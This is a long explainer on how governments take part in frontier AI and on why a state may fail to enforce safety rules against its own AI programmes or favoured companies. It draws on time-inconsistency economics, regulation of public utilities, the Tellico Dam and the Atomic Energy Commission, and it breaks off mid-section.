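# Government involvement in frontier AI and the problem of a state regulating its own AI programmes

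## How states take part in frontier AI, and why their own rules may not bind them

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, build most of these models. Governments buy the models, adapt them, invest in the industry and sometimes run their own AI projects, largely for national security. They also write and enforce the law on AI, so a government may have to decide whether to apply a safety rule to its own project, or to a company it depends on, when doing so would hurt its interests.

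A state-run AI programme is an AI system or project that a government builds, directs or operates itself, with or without contractors. A national champion is a company that a government favours because it sees the company's success as a national interest. This status is usually informal, but in November 2026 the Trump administration was planning to formally designate more than two dozen US companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. The designation could bring them faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal financing.

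### Five forms of involvement

A government can take part in frontier AI in at least five ways:

- It can contract for a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).
- It can use a model modified for its own purposes. One example is ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, which comes up in a law firm's account of Anthropic's court cases, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
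- It can develop AI itself. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to join its supercomputers and datasets into a single AI platform for science, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump’s New ‘Genesis Mission’ May Hand AI Stocks A Much-Needed Boost* describes.
- It can own part of a developer. The nearest US example is one step removed, since Intel makes chips and not frontier models: the government agreed in August 2025 to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of the company, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.
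- It can control a model's release. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, an episode that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats as the first real test of who decides when a model may go out.

Each form of involvement gives officials a different reason to enforce a rule less strictly. A state that enforces a rule against its AI supplier may lose a tool it uses every day. A state that owns shares in the company loses money. A state that develops AI itself has to stop its own work, and the people who would order the stop may answer to the same minister as the people running the project. Control over release looks more like ordinary regulation, but when officials decide case by case, a company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

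A government can also be involved with the same company in several of these ways. Within about eighteen months, the US government bought Anthropic's models, restricted one of them, barred the company from certain defence work and made plans to call it a national champion.

A government could go further and take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) places this at the extreme end of a range of government control, and points out that the state would not have to seize any company to do this. If its own project took up enough of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model.

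### Why security concerns draw governments in

The most common argument for deeper state involvement is that a rival will otherwise get ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "light-touch" world in which companies develop AI with little government interference, and say they have seen no credible story in which it lasts. They expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance.

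The same fear also discourages regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He thinks this is a bad bargain even on security grounds, because leads do not last. By his figures, the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. That is decent evidence against a durable lead in released models, though it doesn't settle whether a short lead could matter a great deal in a crisis. Either way, a government that believes in the race has a motive both to join it and to loosen the rules.

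Classified work can also lead a government to modify a model it buys. An intelligence agency can't paste its files into a public chatbot. It needs the model inside a secure network, run by people with clearances, and probably adjusted to the agency's material. Some people go further and argue for a state project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate, national and allied projects and finds that a national one may be the most secure, since it can impose strict standards on personnel, buildings and networks. The paper also warns that such a project would concentrate a great deal of power, which someone could use to undermine democracy.

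A state that buys its AI also depends on its supplier, which can refuse some uses. Anthropic, for example, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. A supplier can also fall behind its competitors, and an agency that has built its systems around that supplier's model must then keep using a weaker tool or pay to switch. The Cairo Review essay predicts that once frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the vendor. Owning a share of the supplier, directing development or keeping a second supplier would reduce this dependence, though their costs differ widely.

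Governments also want to keep dangerous capabilities away from others. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review essay argues that a company which does this has already conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But governments are not motivated only by caution. The essay also cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. States often want for themselves the capabilities they most want to deny to others, so the rules they write to restrict those capabilities are likely to exempt the state.

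### Soft nationalisation

Governments have many reasons to take control of the leading AI developers but haven't bought or seized them, most obviously because of the cost. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, pointed out in 2024 that the industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding behind it, and that Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion. The legal problems are no smaller. According to the Cairo Review essay, a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

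Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they can leave. The essay argues that although China could compel a laboratory to cooperate much more easily than Washington could, a nationalised Chinese laboratory might still lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. Private firms are already ahead, so a government starting from scratch would first have to catch up with its own suppliers. Even the Genesis Mission, a state programme, is meant to draw on Nvidia, Dell and other companies for its computers. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump flatly ruled out nationalising frontier laboratories when *Time* asked him, but said he might buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

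Cheng and Katzke predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the government gains increasing control over private AI companies through contracts, security rules, export law and similar tools, without taking full ownership. They thought a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the government consolidating all frontier research, was unlikely. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, runs from monitoring to stationing government liaisons inside a laboratory. Officials would pull the levers one at a time as security worries grew, and would turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort.

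By December 2026 the US record on some of these levers looked like this:

| Lever on the 2024 list | US government action |
|---|---|
| Contracts with developers | $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic, July 2025 |
| Models made for government use | ClaudeGov |
| Early access to new models | Voluntary 30-day access before release, under a June 2026 executive order |
| Limits on deployment | Temporary restriction on Fable 5, June 2026 |
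| Minority shareholding | About 10% of Intel; shares in model developers discussed only |
| Golden share (a special share with a veto over major decisions) | US Steel, 2025; not an AI company |
| Mandatory reporting | In force under a 2023 order, since revoked |
| Licensing of development | Rejected in the June 2026 order |

The forecast has held up fairly well. Contracts and reporting rules existed before 2024, so they are weak evidence of foresight, and the reporting rules have since weakened. The early access is officially voluntary, but the Cairo Review essay cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects it of them. On shares, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of leading developers giving the government 5% of their equity.

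Cheng and Katzke also expected the government to avoid, by default, anything that would hold back American AI research. The restriction on Fable 5 fits poorly with that expectation, although it applied to a release and not to research itself. Their list of levers omits the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March 2026, a supply-chain risk designation, which is a US government finding that bars a supplier from certain federal or defence work on security grounds. The designation pushed Anthropic away from the government, whereas they had pictured the state drawing companies closer.

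A commenter on Cheng and Katzke's essay objected, fairly, that contracts and inspections are ordinary government business, and that calling them nationalisation of any kind could put off people who would happily accept them. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits many of the individual measures badly. It is more useful for describing the overall trend.

Much of what the table lists rests on the discretion of the executive. Congress did not approve the share purchases, according to a Cato Institute analyst interviewed by CBS News, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* cites analysts who say many of the deals have untested legal authority. In the Fable 5 case, officials and companies seem to have improvised the procedure. Discretion lets a government respond quickly, but it also makes the government's promises hard to believe, for a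 reason economists worked out in the 1970s.

### Why a sincere promise may not be believable

Regulatory credibility is the degree to which others have reason to believe that a government will apply its rules even when doing so is against its own interests. A government can lack this credibility even if it acts in good faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning government that fully understands the effects of its actions can end up with a worse result by choosing what is best at each moment.

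Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will not build any. People expect it to change its mind once the houses are up, so they build anyway, and army engineers then build the levees. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

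The mathematics for two periods is short. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the decisions of private people, and $S(x_1,x_2,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ the social good that the government wants to maximise. People choose $x_1$ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so $x_1=X_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, and then $x_2=X_2(x_1,\pi_1,\pi_2)$. In the second period $x_1$ is already history, and a government with discretion picks $\pi_2$ so that

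$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

If it could bind itself at the start, it would add one more term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. The two conditions agree only when it is zero, which happens if nobody acts on expectations or if acting on them doesn't change the outcome.

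Suppose a government promises to halt its AI project if a safety test fails, and the test then fails. Halting would now mean a loss of 8 for the government, in capability and wasted money, and would avoid harm that it values at 5, so it continues the project. Anyone who knew roughly what these two values would be could have predicted this when the government made the promise.

So why promise at all? Suppose, to extend the example, that a believed promise would persuade a rival state to slow its own project, and that this is worth 6 to the government. If the test fails:

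- a promise that others believe and the government keeps leaves it at 6 − 8 = −2;
- a promise that nobody believes leaves it at −5;
- a promise that others believe and the government breaks would leave it at 6 − 5 = +1.

The government would like the +1, but the rival can make the same calculation and doesn't slow down. The government ends up at −5, when a binding promise would have given it −2. As in the flood plain example, being free to choose later leaves the government worse off, here by 3.

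A penalty of more than 3 for carrying on would make the promise credible, because halting would then be the better option for the government. A court could impose the penalty, or a parliament could do so by cutting the budget. Under self-regulation by the state, where a government sets and enforces the rules for its own activities and no outside body can compel it, nobody can impose one. The figure of 5 for the harm is also the government's own valuation. Neighbouring countries might put the harm at 20, but that would not change the decision.

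Reputation can sometimes hold a government to its promises without a penalty. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that a government which expects to make many promises may keep a burdensome one so that people will believe the next. But this works best when outsiders can see what the government does. A classified AI project is close to the worst case, because outsiders may never learn that there was a test, let alone that it failed. Stokey adds that people reasonably fear that a successor will refuse to honour today's promises, and that hard-to-change rules also protect against officials who are misguided, greedy or short-sighted.

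The standard remedy in other industries is to give the decision to an independent agency. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, argues that governments opening a state monopoly to competition needed such an agency because private investors had to believe that the regulator would not favour the old state company. He scored the formal independence of 33 regulators in seven European countries. Britain's telecommunications regulator got 0.74, and ministries that kept the job got zero. He found that the need for credibility explained much of the variation, although the number of political actors able to block a policy change also mattered. The scores measure the independence provided by statute, not whether an agency resisted pressure from ministers.

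The economist Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegating to an agency only moves the problem, since a government that can break a promise can also overrule or abolish the agency. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, tested this in a model where delegation is no harder to undo than any other policy, and found that McCallum was right under some conditions. For AI, the practical question is how hard it would be for a government to take the power back, which is usually easiest on national security grounds.

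### Exemption, leniency and selective enforcement

A rule can fail to bind a state or its favoured companies in three ways, and each leaves different traces.

Exemption means that the rule does not apply. States usually exempt themselves through a national security exclusion, a clause that takes military, intelligence or security uses out of the scope of a law. The EU's AI Act has one. In the example above, exemption would mean that the government had never promised to halt. Exemption is the easiest failure to detect, because the state declares it openly in a statute that anybody can read. It is harder to find out whether a less public rule covers the excluded uses.

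Leniency means that officials do not enforce a rule that applies, as with the broken promise in the example. Outsiders find this much harder to establish, because they have to know about both the violation and the lack of response. The motive can also be unclear. Hindustan Times reports that critics accuse the US Commerce Department of leaving open loopholes through which Chinese companies could obtain advanced Nvidia chips. The department may be favouring a national champion, but the same article mentions a reluctance to anger Beijing during trade talks, which would produce the same inaction. Government share ownership adds to the suspicion of favouritism. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

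Selective enforcement means that officials enforce a rule against companies they dislike and spare the others. In August 2026, a federal court in California held that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. The next month, an appeals court in Washington upheld another designation under a different statute, so the charge remains in dispute. Proving selective enforcement generally requires a comparable company that did much the same thing and was not penalised. With so few frontier developers, there may be no such company.

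Selective enforcement can also be mistaken for credibility. A government that punishes a company it has fallen out with looks strict, but it may lose little by doing so, or even be glad to do it. Enforcement is evidence of credibility only when the government had something to lose, as with the 8 in the example, and applied the rule anyway.

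## How governments treat public plants and state-owned telephone companies

Other kinds of regulation offer far more cases to compare than frontier AI does. In the United States, a city and a private company may run similar power stations under the same clean-air law, so researchers can check whether officials treat the two alike. Economists have made similar comparisons among Europe's telephone companies, some of which belonged to the governments that regulated their competitors. These studies are probably the best available measurements of how governments regulate themselves.

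### Can the government regulate itself?

The question comes from *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal in the National Affairs archive. They thought it was harder for a government agency to change the behaviour of another agency than that of a company. Complaints about bureaucracy were usually about red tape or inefficiency, but this problem remains even when agencies are efficient and responsive. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) sorts Wilson and Rachal's reasons into four obstacles.

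One reason some public bodies can resist regulation is that they have their own sources of money. Private hospitals need payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, which gives the government strong leverage over them. The hospitals of the Veterans Administration had their own funding from Congress, so health officials lacked that leverage. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity and builds dams, funded itself from its earnings and bonds and could resist interference for much the same reason.

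Public bodies also have goals that compete with the rules they must follow. Wilson and Rachal thought TVA had a worse environmental record than most private utilities because its mission was to supply cheap power to poor Americans. The Boston Housing Authority broke the housing code and pointed out in its defence that it had to keep rents low.

An agency also lacks any means of controlling another agency. The government can cancel a private contractor's contract or take the contractor to court, but the federal office that tried to improve other agencies' hiring had no power over their budgets, staff or structure. Finally, agencies are independent of each other and have allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal added that most constitutional scholars believed a court would violate the separation of powers if it settled a dispute between two agencies.

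They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro, *When Governments Regulate Governments*). People who wanted more regulation might therefore have to favour leaving day-to-day management in private hands. If the same applies to AI, a government that cares about strict safety rules would have a reason not to build the systems itself.

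### The Tellico Dam

A famous example is TVA's Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. Construction began in 1967, and the project was largely complete when environmentalists sued to stop it. The reservoir threatened the snail darter, a three-inch fish then known only from that stretch of river. The Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to ensure that its projects do not jeopardise endangered species, and in June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against TVA by six votes to three.

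Congress responded by amending the Act to create a cabinet-level committee that could exempt a project if there was no reasonable alternative, if the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives, and if it was in the public interest. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), all seven members voted in January 1979 to refuse Tellico an exemption. TVA's own report had described an alternative in which part of the dam would be removed and the valley developed around a free-flowing river. The committee's staff found that the costs and benefits of this alternative were comparable to those of the original plan. On the same day, the committee did exempt a dam in Wyoming, on condition that the builders protected the habitat of the whooping crane downstream.

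A court and a panel of senior federal officials had both held a federal project to the rule after the government had spent most of the money, but Congress overrode them. According to *Tellico Dam* (1979), an account by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, supporters slipped an exemption into a House spending bill, which passed by voice vote without debate. The League's scorecard entry *Endangered Species* (1979) records that the Senate's version had no exemption, but that on 10 September the Senate accepted the House language by 48 votes to 44. The language also freed the dam from all other federal laws. The Carter administration had opposed the exemption, but the President signed the bill, and the dam opened that November.

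The case supports McCallum's objection that a government can take back what it delegates. Here it did so in less than eight months, although Congress had to pass a law and the Senate vote was close. The case also shows a way round one of Wilson and Rachal's obstacles. Private citizens brought the suit, so the courts never had to settle a dispute between two agencies. The citizens could do this because the dam was easy to see and the Act gave them grounds to sue.

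A private company with friends in Congress might have won the same favour, though, and Koppell raises this kind of objection to the whole 1977 argument. Wilson and Rachal's examples of failure were all public bodies. Without private cases for comparison, he writes, they could show at most that government cannot regulate anyone. He also doubts some of their contrasts. Officials can seldom withhold federal money from a hospital because the measure is so blunt. Regulators of private industry also have to balance competing goals, and companies lobby skilfully, often with more money and fewer restrictions than an agency has.

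Koppell coded and compared 16 published case studies of regulation, eight of public bodies and eight of private ones. Regulators relied on penalties in six of the eight cases in each group. He classed the relationship as cooperative in four public cases and two private ones. The courts were also active in four public cases and two private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal would have predicted. He called the results inconclusive, and recoding just two cases would erase either difference. The finding on cooperation would be ambiguous even in a larger sample, because a regulator on friendly terms with an agency may be getting good results or may have stopped trying.

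### Konisky and Teodoro's model

The political scientists Konisky and Teodoro supplied a theory that covers both public and private bodies, and the data to test it. In their theory, a regulated body decides whether to comply, and if it doesn't, the regulator decides whether to punish it.

The regulated body complies if complying costs it less than it can expect to lose by violating the rule. Konisky and Teodoro put this in words, but it is easy to write in symbols:

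$$k+m \;<\; p\,(1-q)\,F + r$$

On the left, $k$ is the direct cost of complying, such as filters and the staff to run them, and $m$ is the cost of obtaining the money. On the right, $p$ is the chance that the regulator imposes a penalty, $F$ is the size of the penalty, $q$ is the chance that the violator gets it overturned, and $r$ is other losses, such as customers who leave.

Konisky and Teodoro assume that the direct cost $k$ and the penalty $F$ are the same for everyone. The other terms differ:

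- Getting the money ($m$) costs an agency more. A private utility can usually pass the expense on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges or approve the investment.
- The chance of a penalty ($p$) is lower for an agency, for reasons that come from the regulator's side of the model.
- An agency is more likely to get a penalty overturned ($q$), because it has allies in the legislature and a better record in the courts.
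- The other losses ($r$) are smaller for an agency. A company can lose market share and shareholder value, sometimes more than the fine itself. A city water department keeps its customers.

The regulator punishes a violation if tolerating it would cost more than punishing it:

$$T \;>\; c + qT$$

Here $T$ is the cost of letting the violation stand, which Konisky and Teodoro assume is the same whoever commits it, and $c$ is the cost of imposing the penalty. The last term is included because the violation still stands if the penalty fails on appeal. Punishing an agency costs more because both $q$ and $c$ are higher. The regulator may depend on the agency's services, or see its managers as fellow public servants. A fine on a public body also falls on the public the regulator is meant to protect, and closing the body down is rarely realistic. Konisky and Teodoro note, for example, that the Environmental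 Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

To see how the two decisions interact, suppose a company and a city each run a power station that needs the same new filter.

| | Company | City |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of the filter ($k$) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of getting the money ($m$) | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty for not fitting it ($F$) | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of overturning the penalty ($q$) | 10% | 50% |
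| Other losses from violating ($r$) | 3 | 1 |
| Regulator's cost of tolerating the violation ($T$) | 6 | 6 |
| Regulator's cost of imposing the penalty ($c$) | 2 | 4 |

If the company doesn't install the filter, punishing it costs the regulator 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6, which is less than 6, so the regulator punishes. The company can predict this, and violating the rule would cost it 0.9 × 12 + 3 = 13.8 on average, while complying costs 11, so it installs the filter.

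Punishing the city would cost the regulator 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, which is more than 6, so the regulator does not punish the violation. The city can predict this. It expects to lose only 1 by violating, while complying would cost it 15, so it leaves the filter off.

Raising the fine changes nothing here, because the regulator would not impose it. Suppose a reform made penalties harder to overturn and cut the city's chances on appeal to 30 per cent. The regulator would then lose 5.8 by punishing the city, just under 6, so it would impose the fine. But the city would expect to lose only 0.7 × 12 + 1 = 9.4, and would still rather risk the fine than spend 15 to comply. The city would comply only if the reform were combined with a fine of more than 20. The size of a penalty on a public body therefore matters only if the penalty can survive a political appeal. The same is true of a penalty meant to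 make credible a promise to halt a failing AI project.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes, for instance, that the regulator knows about every violation.

### What the power plants, hospitals and water utilities showed

Konisky and Teodoro tested the predictions that public bodies violate rules more often than similar companies and that regulators punish them less severely. They used EPA records for two US laws. The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. About 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals were public. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. About 89 per cent of the utilities were public.

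They chose these industries because public and private facilities in them do much the same work. Comparing public hospitals with private ones is fairer than comparing a city incinerator with an aluminium smelter. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, to account for factors such as facility size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

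| Outcome | Usual level | Difference for public bodies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air: any non-compliance in a year | 11% of facilities | 1 percentage point higher (about 9% more) | Yes |
| Air: serious, often persistent violation in a year | 5% of facilities | 1 percentage point higher (about 20% more) | Yes |
| Water: health violations per utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 higher (14% more) | Yes |
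| Water: monitoring violations per utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 higher (29% more) | Yes |
| Air: any sanction on a violator | | About 1% less likely | No |
| Air: a fine on a violator | | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement against a violator | | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence on violations is fairly strong, because all four measures point the same way under two different laws. But the differences are modest in absolute terms, and most public plants complied most of the time. A difference of one percentage point means about one more violator a year among a hundred public plants than among a hundred similar private ones.

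The largest gap is in water monitoring. A health violation can happen because the river is dirty, which is not the manager's fault. A monitoring violation means that staff failed to take enough samples, analyse them properly, report problems quickly or tell the public what was in the water. Konisky and Teodoro regard it as the better indicator of how ownership affects compliance, because it depends largely on management. If the same pattern held for AI, a state programme would fall furthest behind on testing and reporting, the duties that let outsiders find out about its other failures.

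The evidence for leniency is weaker. Only the result on fines is clear, and it amounts to about five percentage points. The difference in sanctions for air pollution is close to zero. The water result has a p-value of 0.18, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time if ownership had no effect. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts because their data cover nearly every reported violation rather than a sample. Sampling error is then not the problem, but individual enforcement decisions also vary for reasons unrelated to ownership, and complete records don't remove that chance variation.

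Officials may also have an innocent reason to fine public bodies less often. An official may think it pointless to fine a city hospital, since the money would come from patients and taxpayers, and may send a warning or an order instead. Public bodies would then be sanctioned about as often as private ones but fined less often, which is the pattern in the data. The model allows for this motive, but the data can't show how much of the gap in fines is due to favouritism.

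These findings also cannot show that public managers break rules because they expect to get away with it. Some may just be short of money. Public hospitals and utilities are often the providers of last resort and work in harder conditions than private ones, which the controls for local poverty capture only roughly. Konisky and Teodoro would reply that the shortage is itself political, because it is hard to get elected officials to pay. The reason for the violations hardly matters to a patient or a water customer, but it matters for policy because a subsidy would fix a lack of money and would do little about an agency that counts on leniency.

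Two further results complicate this finding. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air study from power plants and hospitals to all the large facilities in the EPA's records, public ownership was still associated with more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They plausibly attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, who studied the same drinking-water law in 2008, concluded that public and private systems differed little once other factors were equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's tables contain several such differences, and that the two sets of results broadly agree after allowing for differences in method. They are defending their own thesis, but both readings are compatible with a small difference between public and private systems.

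Older research is also divided. Evan Ringquist and Craig Emmert found in 1999 that courts imposed lower civil penalties on government-owned polluters, which supports the idea of leniency. Robert Durant's 1985 study found that TVA had resisted the clean-air and clean-water laws and the Endangered Species Act, but Durant was ultimately optimistic about government regulating itself. The pattern may even be reversed in education. Koppell cites Robert Kagan's observation that public schools respond to regulation better than private schools do.

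### State-owned telephone companies and the price of a connection

A government that owns shares in a company has a more direct reason to favour it than a regulator has to be lenient with a city hospital. European telecoms in the late 1990s were a good test for such favouritism, because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition but many still owned part or all of the old monopoly, known as the incumbent.

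A new telephone company needed access to the incumbent's network because its customers wanted to call people on it. For each such call, the company had to pay the incumbent a fee, called the interconnect rate. Regulators controlled this fee because an incumbent that could set it freely could price its rivals out of the market.

Suppose a new company sells calls at 5 cents a minute and has costs of 3 cents a minute before it pays the incumbent to connect them. It makes a profit of 1 cent a minute if the incumbent charges 1 cent, but nothing if the charge rises to 2 cents, and it will then probably leave the market. On a billion minutes a year, the extra cent brings the incumbent €10 million. A government with 60 per cent of the shares has a €6 million interest in that, not counting the gain from customers the incumbent keeps. The government can get this money without breaking any rule if its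 regulator accepts the incumbent's estimate of what a connection costs. Costs in a telephone network are hard to allocate, so a high estimate is easy to defend.

Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the interconnect rates that new telephone companies paid incumbents in the 15 states that then made up the EU, from 1997 to 2003. They compared these rates with the state's ownership of the incumbent and with a database they built of institutions that affect a regulator's independence. Public ownership was associated with higher rates, which they took as a sign that governments influenced regulation in favour of companies in which they had a substantial stake. The effect was weaker where institutions made the regulator more independent of the government.

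Edwards and Waverman's finding goes further than Gilardi's scores of formal independence because it links institutional independence to a price that a government had a financial reason to influence. The price was less favourable to the state's company where the regulator was more independent. They found that independence reduced this bias, but not that it removed it.

It is uncertain whether state ownership caused these results, partly because the sample covers only fifteen countries over seven years. States that sold their telephone companies early may also have been the keenest on competition, and would then probably have pushed for low interconnect rates and a strong regulator whatever they owned. That could explain part of both findings. Still, the results run in the direction one would expect from the incentives, and interconnect rates are a cleaner measure than violations, because a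 public manager's lack of funds can't explain a high rate.

### Applying the evidence to a secret programme

The telecoms result applies best to government shares in AI companies, because those companies have rivals who know how the regulator treats them and have strong reasons to complain. It applies much less well to a classified government AI project. The closest precedent for such a project is the US nuclear weapons plants, which operated under secrecy for decades.

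The American studies depend on somebody finding out about violations. Water utilities have to test their water, report the results and publish an annual account for their customers. The EPA keeps the records, and researchers can download them. A secret programme may have no equivalent, and a regulator without clearance would not know what to punish. Even a regulator with full access would face different incentives. In Konisky and Teodoro's model, $T$ is the regulator's loss from letting a violation stand. Part of that loss is presumably the blame when people learn about the violation, so $T$ falls if nobody will. In the example of the city power station, lowering $T$ from 6 to 3 widens the gap between punishing and tolerating from 1 to 2.5, so it would take a stronger reform to get the regulator to act.

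The burdens of compliance would also be different for a state AI programme, and not all of them would be heavier. A city struggles to raise the money for a filter, but a national security project with strong political backing may find money easy to get. Its main burden would be delay. If officials believe they are in a race, a three-month safety test takes three months off their lead, and a larger budget can't restore that time.

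Most of the public bodies in the study belonged to towns, counties and states, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. When the EPA fines a city, one government is punishing another. A national AI project and its regulator would belong to the same government, which ought to make enforcement harder. Konisky and Teodoro found more violations among federal bodies under both laws, but when they separated the levels of government, their results on enforcement were mixed, probably because the numbers were so small. The study therefore doesn't show how much more lenient a government is with its own agencies than with another government's.

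Applying the figure of 20 per cent fewer fines to AI would therefore be a mistake. The gaps are modest, but that is weak reassurance, because the researchers measured them under conditions that favour compliance: published standards, routine testing, and plants that neighbours can see and sue. Neighbours could also see Tellico and sue over it, and it still got its exemption, though only through a public vote.

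The lack of a private comparison group is partly a choice. A government could have one body run the same safety tests on its own models and on commercial ones, and publish how many of each failed and what happened next. Without these counts, outsiders would have no way to tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. The counts would reveal far less than the tests themselves, though officials might object that even the counts would help a rival.

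## The US Atomic Energy Commission and the nuclear weapons plants

The agency that owned the American nuclear weapons plants also judged whether they were safe. Until 1975 this was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 also regulated private nuclear power stations while trying to get more of them built. Congress eventually gave the power stations a separate regulator, but let the agency that owned the weapons plants keep regulating them. Comparing the power stations with the weapons plants therefore gives a rough idea of the difference an outside regulator makes.

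### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near monopoly on nuclear technology and put the five AEC commissioners in charge of it. The Act stressed secrecy and weapons, and did not let companies use nuclear energy commercially. A second Act opened the industry to them in 1954. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), the AEC now had to keep making weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

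The AEC hurried to develop nuclear power mostly because it feared falling behind. Forecasters in the early 1950s saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but Britain was making quick progress, and the commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The AEC also needed private investment, and many companies hesitated, so it tried to write safety rules that would not put them off. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology before it was born.

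The AEC's handling of a reactor near Detroit shows how these jobs conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, while the review was still under way, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the agency's congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

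The commissioners approved construction in August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting might delay a very important programme. The company still had to settle the open questions before it could run the reactor. But by then it would have spent most of the money, and refusing a licence would have been much harder, as with the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. The reactor got its licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

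Congress reacted in 1957 by writing the expert panel into law, making its reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor. The committee's staff had also considered a separate safety agency, but advised against it because it would struggle to recruit enough qualified people.

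### The loss of trust and the split of 1974

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the simulated accident, without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, whose core was twelve feet long, so the results were worrying but far from conclusive. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme.

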